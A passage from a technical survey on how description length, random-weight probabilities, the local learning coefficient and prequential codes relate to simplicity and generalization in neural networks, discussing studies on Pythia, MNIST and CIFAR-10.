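On the digits, random weights favour the correct labels enough to make the label code almost 80 per cent shorter than a plain list of the labels. On CIFAR-10 they help very little, and for the fully connected network the code is longer than the plain list. A label code of 2,100 bits means a probability of about 10^(−620), which is far too small to measure by sampling. The researchers therefore estimated it using the Gaussian process and a further approximation. In their comparison, that approximation seems to overestimate probabilities and so make codes too short.

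The error bounds apply to a learner that draws weights at random until one draw fits every training label. Whether they are informative about ordinary training depends on whether gradient descent finds each function as often as this learner does.

### Whether training follows the same probabilities

If a learner draws weights at random and discards every draw that gets a training label wrong, it ends with function f with probability

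P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where S is the training set and P(S) is the probability that a random draw fits it. Functions that do not fit S have probability zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared this with actual training on the seven-input functions. They trained on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions that fit, and recorded how often training arrived at each one. The frequencies agreed well with the calculated probabilities, with some scatter. The agreement depended on the assumed width of the weight distribution, however, and was significantly worse for a narrower one. Plain stochastic gradient descent also often failed to fit the labels, so the researchers used a variant that picks recently misclassified examples more often, as well as the optimizer Adam.

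*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) extended the comparison to standard networks and data sets. The probability of reaching a function by stochastic gradient descent correlated well with the probability of reaching it by random sampling, and a tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. The paper concludes that stochastic gradient descent behaves like random sampling to a first approximation and is not the main source of the preference for simple functions. It also describes second-order effects that depend on the choice of optimizer.

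Such a correlation can't rule out that some other property of these networks makes them generalize well. Testing the bias requires changing it and seeing whether the results of training change too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using ten-layer networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU, max(0, z). In a tanh network, the bias is controlled by σ, the width of the bell curve from which the weights are drawn. As σ grows, the network enters a chaotic regime and its preference for simple functions weakens. In a ReLU network, σ hardly affects this preference.

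The researchers drew 100 million weight settings for each of several values of σ and recorded the functions of seven inputs. At σ = 1, all levels of complexity came up about equally often. At σ = 8, nearly all draws gave complex functions, even though the researchers estimate that the simplest functions are still 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. Most draws give complex functions because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If P(f), the probability of drawing a function f, falls like 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If it falls like 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times more likely than functions of complexity 20.

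The code length also depends on σ. At σ = 8, functions that would take fewer than ten bits if the Zipf formula held have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14), which is 10^25 times the average and gives a code of 45 bits. Such a function would almost certainly not appear in 100 million draws. Its absence would show that it is rare under this sampling rule, but would not be evidence that it is complex.

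Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with σ = 1 did much better on simple target functions, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. With σ = 1, the function that training reached most often was usually simpler than the target, while with σ = 8 the learned functions were typically more complex.

The researchers could also predict how complex the trained function would be. A function that is wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs fits 64 random training examples with a probability of about (1 − 5/128)^64, or 8 per cent. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the probability that a random draw has that complexity. The results matched the dominant trends in 1,000 training runs for each of several targets and training set sizes. The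 first factor depends only on the data and the second only on the random draws, so the optimizer accounted for little of the result in this small system.

For images, the evidence is less direct because Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the probability of fitting the data for systems of this size. They argue instead from similarity to the small case. On 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, test error rose with σ and with depth, as it had for simple functions of seven inputs. Random draws at the larger σ also gave functions whose labels changed more often between nearby images. Mingard and colleagues think the bias explains why large networks generalize at all, and they treat what makes one good network better than another as a separate question. They also write that training is likely to contribute useful preferences, which probably account for much of the progress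 in models such as GPT-4.

Earlier results already pointed to such a contribution. When Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of weights after training, it was about ten times smaller than the variance in their calculations. Using the measured value made their error bounds worse than 50 per cent for every data set with any amount of label noise. They suggested that gradient descent may be more likely than random sampling to end in flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. (The volume of such a region around one trained solution is a different quantity from P(f), which adds up every region that computes f.)

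### Activation functions and preferred complexity

The results for tanh show that not every neural network is biased toward simple functions. *Neural Redshift: Random Networks are not Random Functions* (2024) makes this its main point. It covers continuous inputs and seven activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, including ReLU, tanh, a bell curve and a sine wave. It argues that each architecture is biased toward a particular level of complexity, which random weights already reveal, and that a network generalizes best when this level matches that of the target function. On this account, ReLU networks succeed because many real targets happen to be simple.

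To measure complexity, *Neural Redshift* evaluates a two-input network on a 64 by 64 grid of points and scores the outputs in three ways. The first score is the average frequency of the waves that make up the function on this grid. The second uses polynomials instead of waves, and the third is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the outputs after rounding to ten levels. The frequency score measures smoothness, not program length, so sin(50x) scores high because it oscillates quickly, even though its formula is short. A preference for high frequencies is therefore not always a preference for functions with long programs.

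For comparison, the study includes a network with no preferred frequency, built as a sum of waves with adjustable heights and positions. When trained on 40 per cent of the pixels of a photograph, it reproduced those pixels perfectly and gave essentially random values for the rest. ReLU networks trained on the same pixels smoothed out fine details but could still represent sharp edges where the training pixels required them. With tanh, sine and bell-curve units, larger initial weights produced more high-frequency detail.

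The same experiment showed a difference between training and sampling. The size of the weights had no effect on the complexity of random ReLU networks, but after training, networks that started with larger weights computed visibly different functions. The proposed explanation is that large initial weights make it hard for the optimizer to reach a complex solution. The formal claim in *Neural Redshift* that random weights give one particular complexity with very high probability also seems to conflict with Mingard and colleagues' σ = 1 network, where all complexity levels appeared about equally often. The two studies use different inputs and complexity scores, so both results may be correct in their own settings.

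None of this contradicts the coding inequality, which holds for any architecture and sampling rule. If an architecture favours complex functions, there are so many of them that each has a small P(f) and therefore a long code. Whether the code is useful for the functions one cares about depends on the architecture and sampling rule.

### Random weights in looped networks

All the networks above run through a fixed number of layers. Musat studied looped transformers and found mostly negative results for a link between random weights and short programs when the weights are drawn independently and the network is made ever larger. One might have expected a stronger link than in fixed-depth networks, because looped transformers can run any program and Musat proved that the smallest weight norm in such a network tracks K(f).

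Let d be the number of weights and μ the expected number that are not zero. As d grows, μ either grows without limit or approaches a finite value. If μ grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed bound goes to zero. If μ approaches a finite value, the few non-zero weights are scattered over a huge network. To output a symbol, a network needs a unit with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the part that triggers output. The probability that such a unit exists is at most μ²/d, which is 0.1 per cent for an average of 1,000 non-zero weights among a billion. Almost every network of this kind produces no output for any input and never halts.

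Giving each function f a probability proportional to β^(−N) also fails, where N is the smallest norm of any weights that compute f and β is greater than 1. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, but N grows only like K / log₂ K, so the sum of β^(−N) over all functions is infinite for every β.

This removes one argument for expecting random weights to favour short programs, namely that small networks are both likely and simple. It does not show that large random looped networks compute complicated functions, since a network with a large norm can still compute a simple one. Musat leaves open whether weights of the first kind produce a useful distribution over programs, and has not studied networks whose size is also random.

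## Measuring how far trained weights can move before the loss rises

The probability P(f) adds up every region of weight space that computes the function f. For a single trained network, one can instead examine the region around it, meaning all nearby weights that work about as well. If this region is wide, the network has a short description, because the description need not specify which point in the region training reached.

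Hinton and van Camp's code makes the same saving for single weights. For a whole network, the number of bits is −log₂ of the fraction of weight space the region fills, so a region that fills an eighth of the space takes three bits. A sender and receiver can come close to this length by using the shared random draws described for P(f). The random input weights of disconnected units add nothing to the length because they can take any values.

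The code describes only what all points in the region have in common. If the region contains every nearby setting with a low loss, the receiver gets a network with a low loss, but its answers may differ from the original's. If the region contains only settings whose outputs stay close to the original's, the receiver gets approximately the same function, at least on the inputs the researcher checked.

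### The local learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a solution for which the loss rises by at most ε. As ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is called its multiplicity. The law is central to singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. If m is 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits it takes to halve the tolerance.

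Urdshals and colleagues illustrate the law with two-weight models in which λ is 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The formulas below have the same values of λ, for weights between −1 and 1.

| Rise in loss | Shape of the region | λ | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc | 1 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| w₁² | strip | 1/2 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | cross with one thick arm | 1/4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

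The tolerance is 10,000 times smaller in the last column, so the number of bits in each row grows by λ log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3λ.

Curvature affects only the constant. If the loss rises by 100w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse a tenth as wide, which adds 3.3 bits at every tolerance and leaves λ at 1. In a model with d weights whose loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is d/2. A smaller λ means the loss is flat, or flatter than a parabola, in some directions.

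The multiplicity m matters when flat directions cross. Take the model f(x) = w₁w₂x when the correct answer is always zero. The loss rises in proportion to w₁²w₂², so either weight can change without raising the loss as long as the other is zero. Here λ = 1/2, as for the strip, but m = 2. For a rise of exactly w₁²w₂² and ε = 10⁻⁴, the region fills 5.6 per cent of the square, compared with 1 per cent for the strip.

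For some simple models, λ is known exactly. Rao's *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* shows that λ is r/2 in a regression of rank r. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models, uses d/2 in place of λ, where d is the number of parameters. It therefore overstates the complexity penalty by (d/2 − λ) log n for n data points. With d = 1,000, r = 5 and a million data points, the error is about 9,900 bits.

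### A two-part code for models with flat directions

Urdshals and colleagues prove that λ determines the length of a particular two-part code. The sender and receiver share a model, such as a network architecture, and proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a finite list of probability distributions, chosen so that every distribution the model can express is within a divergence of ε from one on the list.
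2. They give each distribution on the list a codeword of log(1/v) bits, where v is the fraction of weight space that comes within ε of it.
3. The sender finds the distribution that best fits the n data points, sends the codeword of the nearest one on the list, and encodes the data with that.

The architecture determines the codeword lengths. A distribution gets a short codeword if many weight settings approximate it, just as a function with a high P(f) does, except that the weight settings now only have to match the distribution within a tolerance.

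The excess length is the difference between this message and the shortest possible one for somebody who already knew the true distribution. It is roughly log(1/v) for the codeword plus nε for the data, because the listed distribution is slightly wrong. A finer list lengthens the first term and shortens the second. If we use the volume law and ignore m, the sum λ ln(1/ε) + nε is smallest when ε = λ/n, so the tolerance should shrink in proportion to 1/n. Substituting this gives the theorem's result:

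excess length = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows

For a million data points, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits. A model of 1,000 weights has an excess of about 10,000 bits if λ = 500 and about 1,000 if λ = 50. The bounded term, which includes the constant c from the volume law, does not grow with the data but could be enormous for a large network. The theorem also assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their distribution exactly. Nobody could write out the list for a real network.

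The formula also predicts that the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 nats above the optimum and λ = 10, while solution B reaches the optimum with λ = 50. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If we compare message lengths for n data points using n times the loss plus λ ln n, A gives the shorter message up to about 530,000 data points, and B does after that. *Patterning* (2026) relies on the case where the losses are equal, so λ determines which solution Bayesian learning favours. For ordinary training by gradient descent, Urdshals and colleagues regard the corresponding pattern as an empirical observation without a mature theory.

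### From volume to bits per weight

The two-part code is not how anyone compresses a network. To connect λ with rounding, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. If every weight is rounded to a grid with spacing h, each grid cell has volume h^d. For the loss to rise by at most ε, the cell around the solution should fit inside the region of volume V(ε). They replace this requirement with the weaker one that the cell's volume not exceed the region's. Ignoring constants and m, the coarsest permissible grid has

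h^d = ε^λ

and since each weight needs about log₂(1/h) bits, taking logarithms gives

bits per weight = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

With λ = d/2 this is half of log₂(1/ε), and a smaller λ reduces it in proportion.

However, a cell with a small volume may still not fit. For the strip, d = 2 and λ = 1/2, so at ε = 10⁻⁴ the formula permits a spacing of 0.1. The strip extends only 0.01 on either side of its centre, so moving w₁ by half a grid step raises the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. If both weights are rounded equally, w₂ also needs a fine grid, even though it could take any value. A code designed around the flat direction could save those bits, but flat directions in a network may not line up with individual weights.

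### Rounding the Pythia models

The formula predicts that networks with a higher λ need more bits. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, or saved weights, from many points in training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They excluded later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed to have become unstable.

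They rounded each model's weights to about n_q evenly spaced values between −M and M, clipping weights outside that range, and searched for the M that gave the lowest loss. The critical n_q is the smallest n_q at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5 nats. They chose this tolerance because the curves of loss against n_q bend there. A rise of 0.5 nats is large, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 39 per cent on average.

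The critical n_q rose with the estimated λ during training, and a straight line fitted a large range of checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98. The fits exclude some checkpoints, shown as transparent points in the plots, so the high R² describes only selected stretches of training. The quantization procedure also failed for the 90,000-step checkpoints of the 14-million and 70-million-weight models. Other tolerances gave curves of a similar shape, but the linear fits were worse when M was the largest weight.

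In the formula, the number of bits, log₂ n_q, is proportional to λ, but the fitted lines relate λ to n_q itself. A line can fit both relationships over a narrow range. More seriously, λ and the critical n_q both generally rise during training, and the plots of n_q against training step look much like those against λ. Almost any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with n_q in the same way. A stronger test would compare networks that have different values of λ at the same stage of training.

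The appendices describe other ways of compressing or disturbing the same models:

- **Factorization.** The researchers replaced weight matrices in selected layers with products of smaller ones. Models with a higher λ mostly had to keep more of their parameters, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model the trend flattened late in training.
- **Noise.** When the noise was proportional to the size of each weight, models with a higher λ mostly tolerated less of it. Noise of the same size for every weight gave no such clear pattern, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
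- **Pruning.** The researchers removed attention heads at random and retrained the model for 1,000 steps. The resulting loss curves were so irregular that they did not compare them with λ.

All of these comparisons use an estimate of λ, because nobody knows the true value for a large transformer. The estimate comes from a random walk that starts at the trained weights, follows the gradient with added noise, and is pulled back towards its starting point. The estimate equals the average rise in loss during the walk multiplied by a setting called nβ. Computing it for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

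With nβ = 30, the value used for Pythia, an estimate of 100 means that the loss during the walk averaged 3.3 nats above its starting point, but λ is defined by rises close to zero. Urdshals and colleagues report that changing nβ changes the estimates, that the value recommended by theory is unstable in practice, and that neural networks do not meet all the mathematical conditions for such walks. The method is accurate for deep linear networks, whose λ is known from theory.

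They also list as a problem that their estimates of λ are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. If λ were 500 for the largest Pythia model, which has 6.9 billion weights, the formula would give 500 bits for the entire network at ε = 0.5, or less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Rounding needs at least one bit per weight. The experiments therefore support at most a trend within each model, and the estimates of λ cannot serve as code lengths.

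### Estimating the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume directly instead of how fast it shrinks. Their region contains the weights one can reach in a straight line from the trained network while the average divergence from its predictions stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. They measure the region's size by its probability under the distribution used to draw the initial weights, because ordinary volume can be infinite. In a data set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the predictions.

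The estimator picks random directions, measures how far the weights can move in each before the loss reaches the cutoff, and averages the n-th power of these distances, where n is the number of weights. In a space of millions of dimensions, a few rare directions contribute almost all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Suppose a region extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1, but a typical random direction reaches the edge after about 0.014. With 1,000 weights, the estimate is too small by a factor of around 10⁸⁵⁰.

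Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by favouring directions that are likely to be flat, using statistics that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight. The probability that the estimate exceeds the true volume by a factor of a million is still at most one in a million. A larger estimate is therefore nearly always a better one, and −log₂ of the estimate is a safe upper bound on the description length.

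For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a network drawn from the initial distribution has a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the low-loss region around the trained weights. This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, whereas the weights at 32 bits each take about 1 billion. The bound is valid but worse than storing the weights directly. Either the estimator still misses most of the volume, or the initial distribution is a poor code for trained weights, which may lie far from where they started. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

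Comparisons between networks may be more informative. The researchers trained an image network of 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version that also learned to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended up with a smaller estimated volume, and so a longer description. The difference in volume appeared even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, and it fell below the other only after about 30,000 steps. In the Pythia model, the volume shrank throughout training, as expected if describing the network takes more bits as it learns.

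Scherlis and Belrose's results also conflict with the estimates of λ. As they varied the cutoff ε for the Pythia model, the volume changed as though λ were n/2, or about 15 million, while Urdshals and colleagues' estimates for the Pythia models are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from their use of divergence instead of loss, or from the bell curve they use to measure volume, which cuts off flat directions. The estimator itself may also contribute. A random direction nearly always includes some movement in a steep direction, so the distance to the edge shrinks like √ε even if much of the space is flat. The volume estimate depends on the n-th power of this distance, so it shrinks like ε^(n/2) for almost any network.

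### Low coefficients and simple functions

Even an exact value of λ would not show that a function is simple. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues this with a model that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Both x² and x⁴ fit the single training point x = 1, f(x) = 1. Skalse considers x² the simpler guess but claims that x⁴ has the lower λ, because the parameters can move in more directions around it without changing the function. A Bayesian learner with this model would then favor the more complicated function.

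The example does not work as stated. If the loss covers many different inputs, it rises with the squared error in each of the five coefficients. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether its parameters must multiply to 0 or to 1, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model, including x² and x⁴. Only the multiplicity differs, and it is higher for x² than for x⁴, which slightly favours the simpler function. If the loss covers only the one training point, λ is 1/2 at every solution.

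A model with one parameter does what Skalse wanted:

f(x) = w²x² + (1 − w²)x⁴

Every value of w fits the training point. If the true function is x⁴, which is the function at w = 0, the loss near that point rises like w⁴, so λ = 1/4. If the true function is x², which is the function at w = 1, the loss near that point rises like (w − 1)², so λ = 1/2. When w is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the coefficient of x⁴ is at least 0.99 in 10 per cent of draws, while the coefficient of x² is that large in only 0.5 per cent.

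In the same model, λ depends on the formula used to represent the function, the loss and the data, as well as on the function itself. If w replaces w² in the formula, λ is 1/2 for both functions. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, λ for x² falls to 1/4. If the data contain only the inputs −1, 0 and 1, where x² and x⁴ agree, changing w never changes the loss, and λ is zero. For this reason, Skalse calls it a type error to describe a function as having a low λ.

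In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, who later led the work on Pythia, agreed that λ and Kolmogorov complexity are different. He described λ as the number of bits needed to refine an almost correct parameter a little further, a number that depends on the model. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but said it gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

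Other replies gave reasons why low λ and simplicity might be correlated in actual networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces lie on the same line, the point where they meet can slide along it without changing the function, so a function with fewer bends leaves the weights more freedom to move. Similarly, if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and more ways to represent the same function. Skalse answered that the second argument assumes small networks are a good match for the world. He accepted that his polynomial was pathological and that low λ "almost certainly is correlated with simplicity" in neural networks, but he denied that the theory's mathematics establishes this.

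The coding inequality for P(f) limits how wrong a simplicity measure based on volume can be, because a function whose region fills a large fraction of weight space has a short description given the architecture. An architecture that gave a large volume to a patternless table of 87,000 bits would itself have to contain most of the table. A low λ alone doesn't guarantee a short description, because λ omits the constant c and a region with a low λ can still be tiny.

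Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that Skalse's preferred explanation, a bias in the parameter-function map, could count as part of singular learning theory. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) linked the theory to algorithmic information theory, the study of Kolmogorov complexity, through an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks. This bound also covers inputs from a different distribution than the training data, which the theory's usual bound does not.

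Researchers also disagree about how much data the volume law needs. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* grants that the theory becomes exact for a fixed network with enough data, but argues that its errors at realistic amounts of data can be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. Murfet regards this as an empirical question and says the formulas have worked surprisingly well for small models. The problem can arise even with a single weight w. If the loss rises by w⁴ + 0.0001w², the second term dominates close to zero and λ is 1/2. But for tolerances well above 10⁻⁸, the first term dominates and the volume shrinks as though λ were 1/4. With a million data points, the tolerance in the two-part code is around 10⁻⁶, so 1/4 would describe the code length better than the true λ.

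## Describing trained weights by the seed, the data and the training code

Training turns a random start and a data set into weights, so one can describe the weights by describing the run that produced them. If the run is deterministic, then

K(θ) ≤ s + K(data) + K(code) + c

where s is the length of the random seed in bits and c covers the few instructions that join the parts together. The program behind this bound prints the training data, runs the training code on them with the given seed, and outputs the resulting weights. The code has to include everything that affects the result, such as the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps.

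The adding network has a short description of this kind. One line of Python generates its training answers, and the seed determines which 30 per cent of the questions are used for training. A training program that uses no outside libraries might have 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits. K(θ) would then be at most about 80,000 bits, although the weights take up 7.3 million. Compressing the weights with bzip2 does not remove the noise in them, because bzip2 cannot find the training program. Even the initial weights, which look like noise, are computed from a seed of perhaps 32 bits.

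Adding an instruction to run the trained network on an input turns this into a bound on the function. The bound covers all the network's scores as well as its answers, including those for the 1.47 million strings that are not proper questions.

The bound hardly depends on how long the network was trained, because changing the number of steps changes only one number in the code. The adding network memorized its training questions long before it could answer new ones, but its weights at both stages have descriptions of almost the same length. This length therefore can't be used to tell whether a network has learned addition or only memorized its training questions.

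### Repeating a run exactly

The bound applies only to weights that the program reproduces to the last bit, and fixing the seed is not enough to ensure this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes two groups of obstacles. Software randomness includes the seeds, the shuffling of the data and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Hardware nondeterminism includes variation in the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers.

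The order in which numbers are added matters because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of processor combine the partial sums differently.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes a run that repeats on its own machine from one that gives identical bits on any hardware. A bound on K(θ) needs only the first kind of run, provided that the program also contains a simulator of that machine's arithmetic. Writing the simulator is difficult because, according to *Hawkeye* (2026), the units that multiply matrices on NVIDIA processors follow hardware-specific steps that programmers can observe only in part. The alternative is to train with operations that add numbers in the same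 order on different hardware, such as the rewritten versions of common operations in a library described in *Verde* (2025).

If the order depends on which thread finishes first, the seed no longer determines the weights, and the description must also record the order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* cites a record-and-replay method that reproduced seven models exactly.

Rerunning the training with slight differences may produce a different function. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that the same training on two types of NVIDIA processor can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions.

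The decoder also has to repeat the whole training run to recover the weights. Loading a weight file takes seconds or minutes, while training a large language model occupies thousands of processors for weeks. So the description bounds K(θ), but it bounds time-bounded complexity only if the time limit allows for training.

### Data that the receiver already has

The MNIST training images contain 60,000 × 784 pixels of eight bits each, or 376 million bits before compression. The 431,000 weights of LeNet-5 take only 13.8 million bits. But if the receiver already has the images, the sender needs to describe only the labels and the training code. The labels take 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199,000 bits, and with 80,000 bits of code the total is about 280,000 bits. The description would be no longer for a network with a billion weights and a similar training program.

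A language model's training text is both its input and what it learns to predict, so the sender cannot leave most of it out. At the usual 20 training tokens per weight, and an optimistic 2 bits per token after compression, the text takes 40 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 bits usually used to store a weight. The training text of the Pythia models is also longer than their weights. The description is short only if the receiver already has the text, in which case it takes perhaps 100,000 bits for billions of weights. Since that figure leaves out the text, it doesn't show that the function is simple by itself.

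Describing the weights by the seed, the data and the training code gives no useful guarantee about test error either. A code that lists all 60,000 labels explicitly can fit any labels, so its bound on test error is no better than the error rate of guessing, as it was for shuffled labels.

### The complexity of a network that fits random labels

Random labels, such as the shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, can hardly be described more briefly than by listing them, so a network that fits them must be about as complex as the list. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) prove that for n independent random choices among C classes, any code takes at least n log₂ C − δ − 1 bits with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ), even if it can use the images.

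If a network gets every training label right, running its function on each image in turn prints the list, so

K(f_θ | images) ≥ n log₂ C − δ − 1 − c

where c is the length of the loop over the images. With 60,000 labels, ten classes and δ = 10, the right-hand side is about 199,300 bits minus c, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

If a network gets some of the labels wrong, recovering the labels from it also takes a list of corrections. For a network that is wrong on 10 per cent of the images, listing those images with their correct labels takes about 47,000 bits, so its function has a complexity of at least about 152,000 bits. At 90 per cent errors, the corrections take as many bits as the labels, and the lower bound falls to zero.

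The training run gives a matching upper bound, because anyone who has the images and the training code can reproduce the network from the labels and the seed. The complexity of the network's function, given the images and the code, is therefore 199,300 bits to within perhaps a few thousand bits. Almost no other trained network's complexity is known this precisely.

However, the labels must be truly random. Researchers usually shuffle labels with a pseudorandom generator, so the seed and a short program can reproduce the whole list. Such labels have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, and so does a network trained on them, not counting the training code.

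Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on MNIST to minimize the length of a code like Hinton and van Camp's, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With the true labels, the message was shorter than the plain list of labels, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, the message was as long as the plain list, and the weights contained no information.

### Sending labels with a network that is still learning

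For real labels, a prequential code can be far shorter than the plain list. Blier and Ollivier's version for MNIST works as follows, with a receiver who has the images, the training code and the seed:

1. The sender transmits the first 8 labels plainly, which takes 27 bits.
2. Both parties train the same network on those 8 examples. The sender codes the next 8 labels with the network's predictions, using −log₂ p bits for a label to which the network gives probability p.
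3. Both retrain on all 16 examples and use the result for the next 16 labels. They continue doubling until a network trained on 32,768 examples codes the remaining 27,232.

The sender never transmits a weight. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network on them, so the prequential length L_preq can replace the plain list in the bound on the weights:

K(θ | images) ≤ L_preq + s + K(code) + c

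With an eight-layer convolutional network, L_preq was 4,100 bits for MNIST, or 0.07 bits per label. Most of the later labels take almost no bits because the network already predicts them confidently. The repeated training adds roughly one pass over the data for each pass in the final run, since the earlier training sets total about 65,500 examples.

Blier and Ollivier compared this code with others that send the same labels:

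| Code | MNIST, bits | CIFAR-10, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
| Pruned or rounded weights | over 400,000 | over 14 million |
| Random subspace, 32 bits per number | over 9,280 | over 92,800 |
| Variational (Hinton and van Camp's type) | 22,200 | 89,000 |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 45,300 |
| Prequential with switching | 4,050 | 34,600 |

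The entries marked "over" count only the bits for the weights and leave out those for correcting the network's predictions. The text of the study gives 24,100 bits for the variational code on MNIST. The networks with the best prequential codes classified 99.5 per cent of test images correctly on MNIST and 93.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, while the subspace networks reached only 90 and 70 per cent.

Later work improved the subspace codes considerably, but on CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues' best network and its corrections still take about 70,000 bits. Their code describes the weights directly, however, whereas the prequential code describes the labels and the receiver must train the network.

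Under classical assumptions, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes for n examples all have the same length when n is large: the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels plus (d/2) log₂ n bits for d parameters. With 13 million weights and 50,000 examples, the parameter term alone would exceed 100 million bits. The actual prequential code is more than 2,000 times shorter, so these networks do not meet the assumptions. Blier and Ollivier leave open why the variational code does so much worse than the prequential code, even though training minimizes the variational code's length directly. They suspect poor optimization, or that independent bell curves are too crude a description of the good weights.

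Prequential codes are inefficient at the start because large networks predict badly after only a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network's predictions encoded new labels in fewer bits than the plain list after about 1,000 labels, but the whole message became shorter than the plain list only after 5,000. Switching fixes much of this and saved almost 11,000 bits. The sender chooses the best of several models for each block, and recording the choices adds a negligible number of bits.

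### Regret as the length of the model

One might hope to divide the prequential message into bits for the labels and bits for the network. Let L̂ be the number of bits the labels would take if the receiver already had the final network. The regret is

R = L_preq − L̂

and Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the information about the data that the trained weights contain. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues try to turn this interpretation into a theorem. Consider all the weights that a training algorithm could produce from a given set of images, with probabilities that depend on how likely each list of labels is. This distribution defines a code for the weights. For deterministic training, the theorem states that the average regret is at least the average length of this code. If training is random, the code length is smaller by the bits that the receiver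 can recover, as in Hinton and van Camp's scheme.

The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels a probability at least as high as their true probability given the weights and images. Yang and colleagues argue that this is typical of networks that fit their data almost perfectly, unless they memorize so strongly that the weights reveal the labels. For fixed weights and images, the network's probabilities and the true probabilities each add up to 1 over all possible lists of labels. The condition is therefore strict: if it holds for every list that could have led to those weights, the two sets of probabilities must be equal. For example, if only two lists could have led to the weights, and they are equally likely, the network must give each a probability of one half. A network that fits one of them almost perfectly gives the other a probability near 0, which violates the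 condition for that list.

A weaker argument gives nearly the same result without the condition. If training is deterministic, the images and labels determine the weights, so an ideal code for the weights is on average no longer than an ideal code for the labels, which is no longer than L_preq. If the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, L̂ is close to zero, so the regret is almost equal to L_preq.

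Either way, the result does not bound K(θ), because the code in the theorem is designed for a receiver who knows how labels depend on images. If every image has one correct label, such a receiver can label the images, run the training and obtain the weights without being sent any message, however complicated the network's function is. The valid bound on complexity is the earlier one, which uses the whole of L_preq and adds the length of the training code.

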